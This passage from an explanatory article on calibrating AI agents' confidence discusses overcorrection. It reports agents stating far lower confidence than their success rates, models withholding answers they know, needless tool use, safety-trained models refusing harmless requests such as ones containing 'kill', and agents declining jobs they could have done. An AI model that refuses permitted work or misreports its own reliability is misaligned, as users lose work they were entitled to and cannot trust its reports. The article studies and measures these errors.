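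As with the chatbots' quiz estimates, a correction based on one kind of task may not suit another, and a new version of the agent may need a new correction curve. Fitting separate curves for different kinds of task can improve discrimination across the whole set, but only because the type of task adds information missing from the agent's forecasts.

### The risk of overcorrection

Most of these remedies lower confidence and can lower it too far. In the household experiment, two of the four trained versions stated an average confidence of 10% or 11% over the first three steps, although about a fifth of their attempts succeeded. An earlier training method also left a model underconfident on easier mathematics questions but still overconfident on harder ones. A prompt to look for bugs could worsen the error in models that already underrate their work, as Claude Opus 5 often did when rebuilding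 programs.

An underconfident agent can also cost its user money. Suppose checking a job costs $1 and always catches a failure, while an unnoticed failure costs $5, so checking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is below 80%. If an agent with a 90% chance of success reports 90%, the user skips the check and loses 50 cents on average. If it reports 70%, the user pays $1 for the check.

Hu and colleagues describe similar problems in training and use. Teaching a model to say "I don't know" can make it withhold answers it knows. An agent that underrates itself may use tools for tasks it could do without them, which takes time and gives it more chances to make mistakes. Safety training can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests when it overestimates their danger, for example because a question contains the word "kill".

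When an agent declines a job it could have done, the mistake is harder to notice than a failure, because nobody sees how the job would have turned out. Developers can measure these mistakes by having the agent attempt a random sample of the jobs it would have turned down and checking how often it succeeds.
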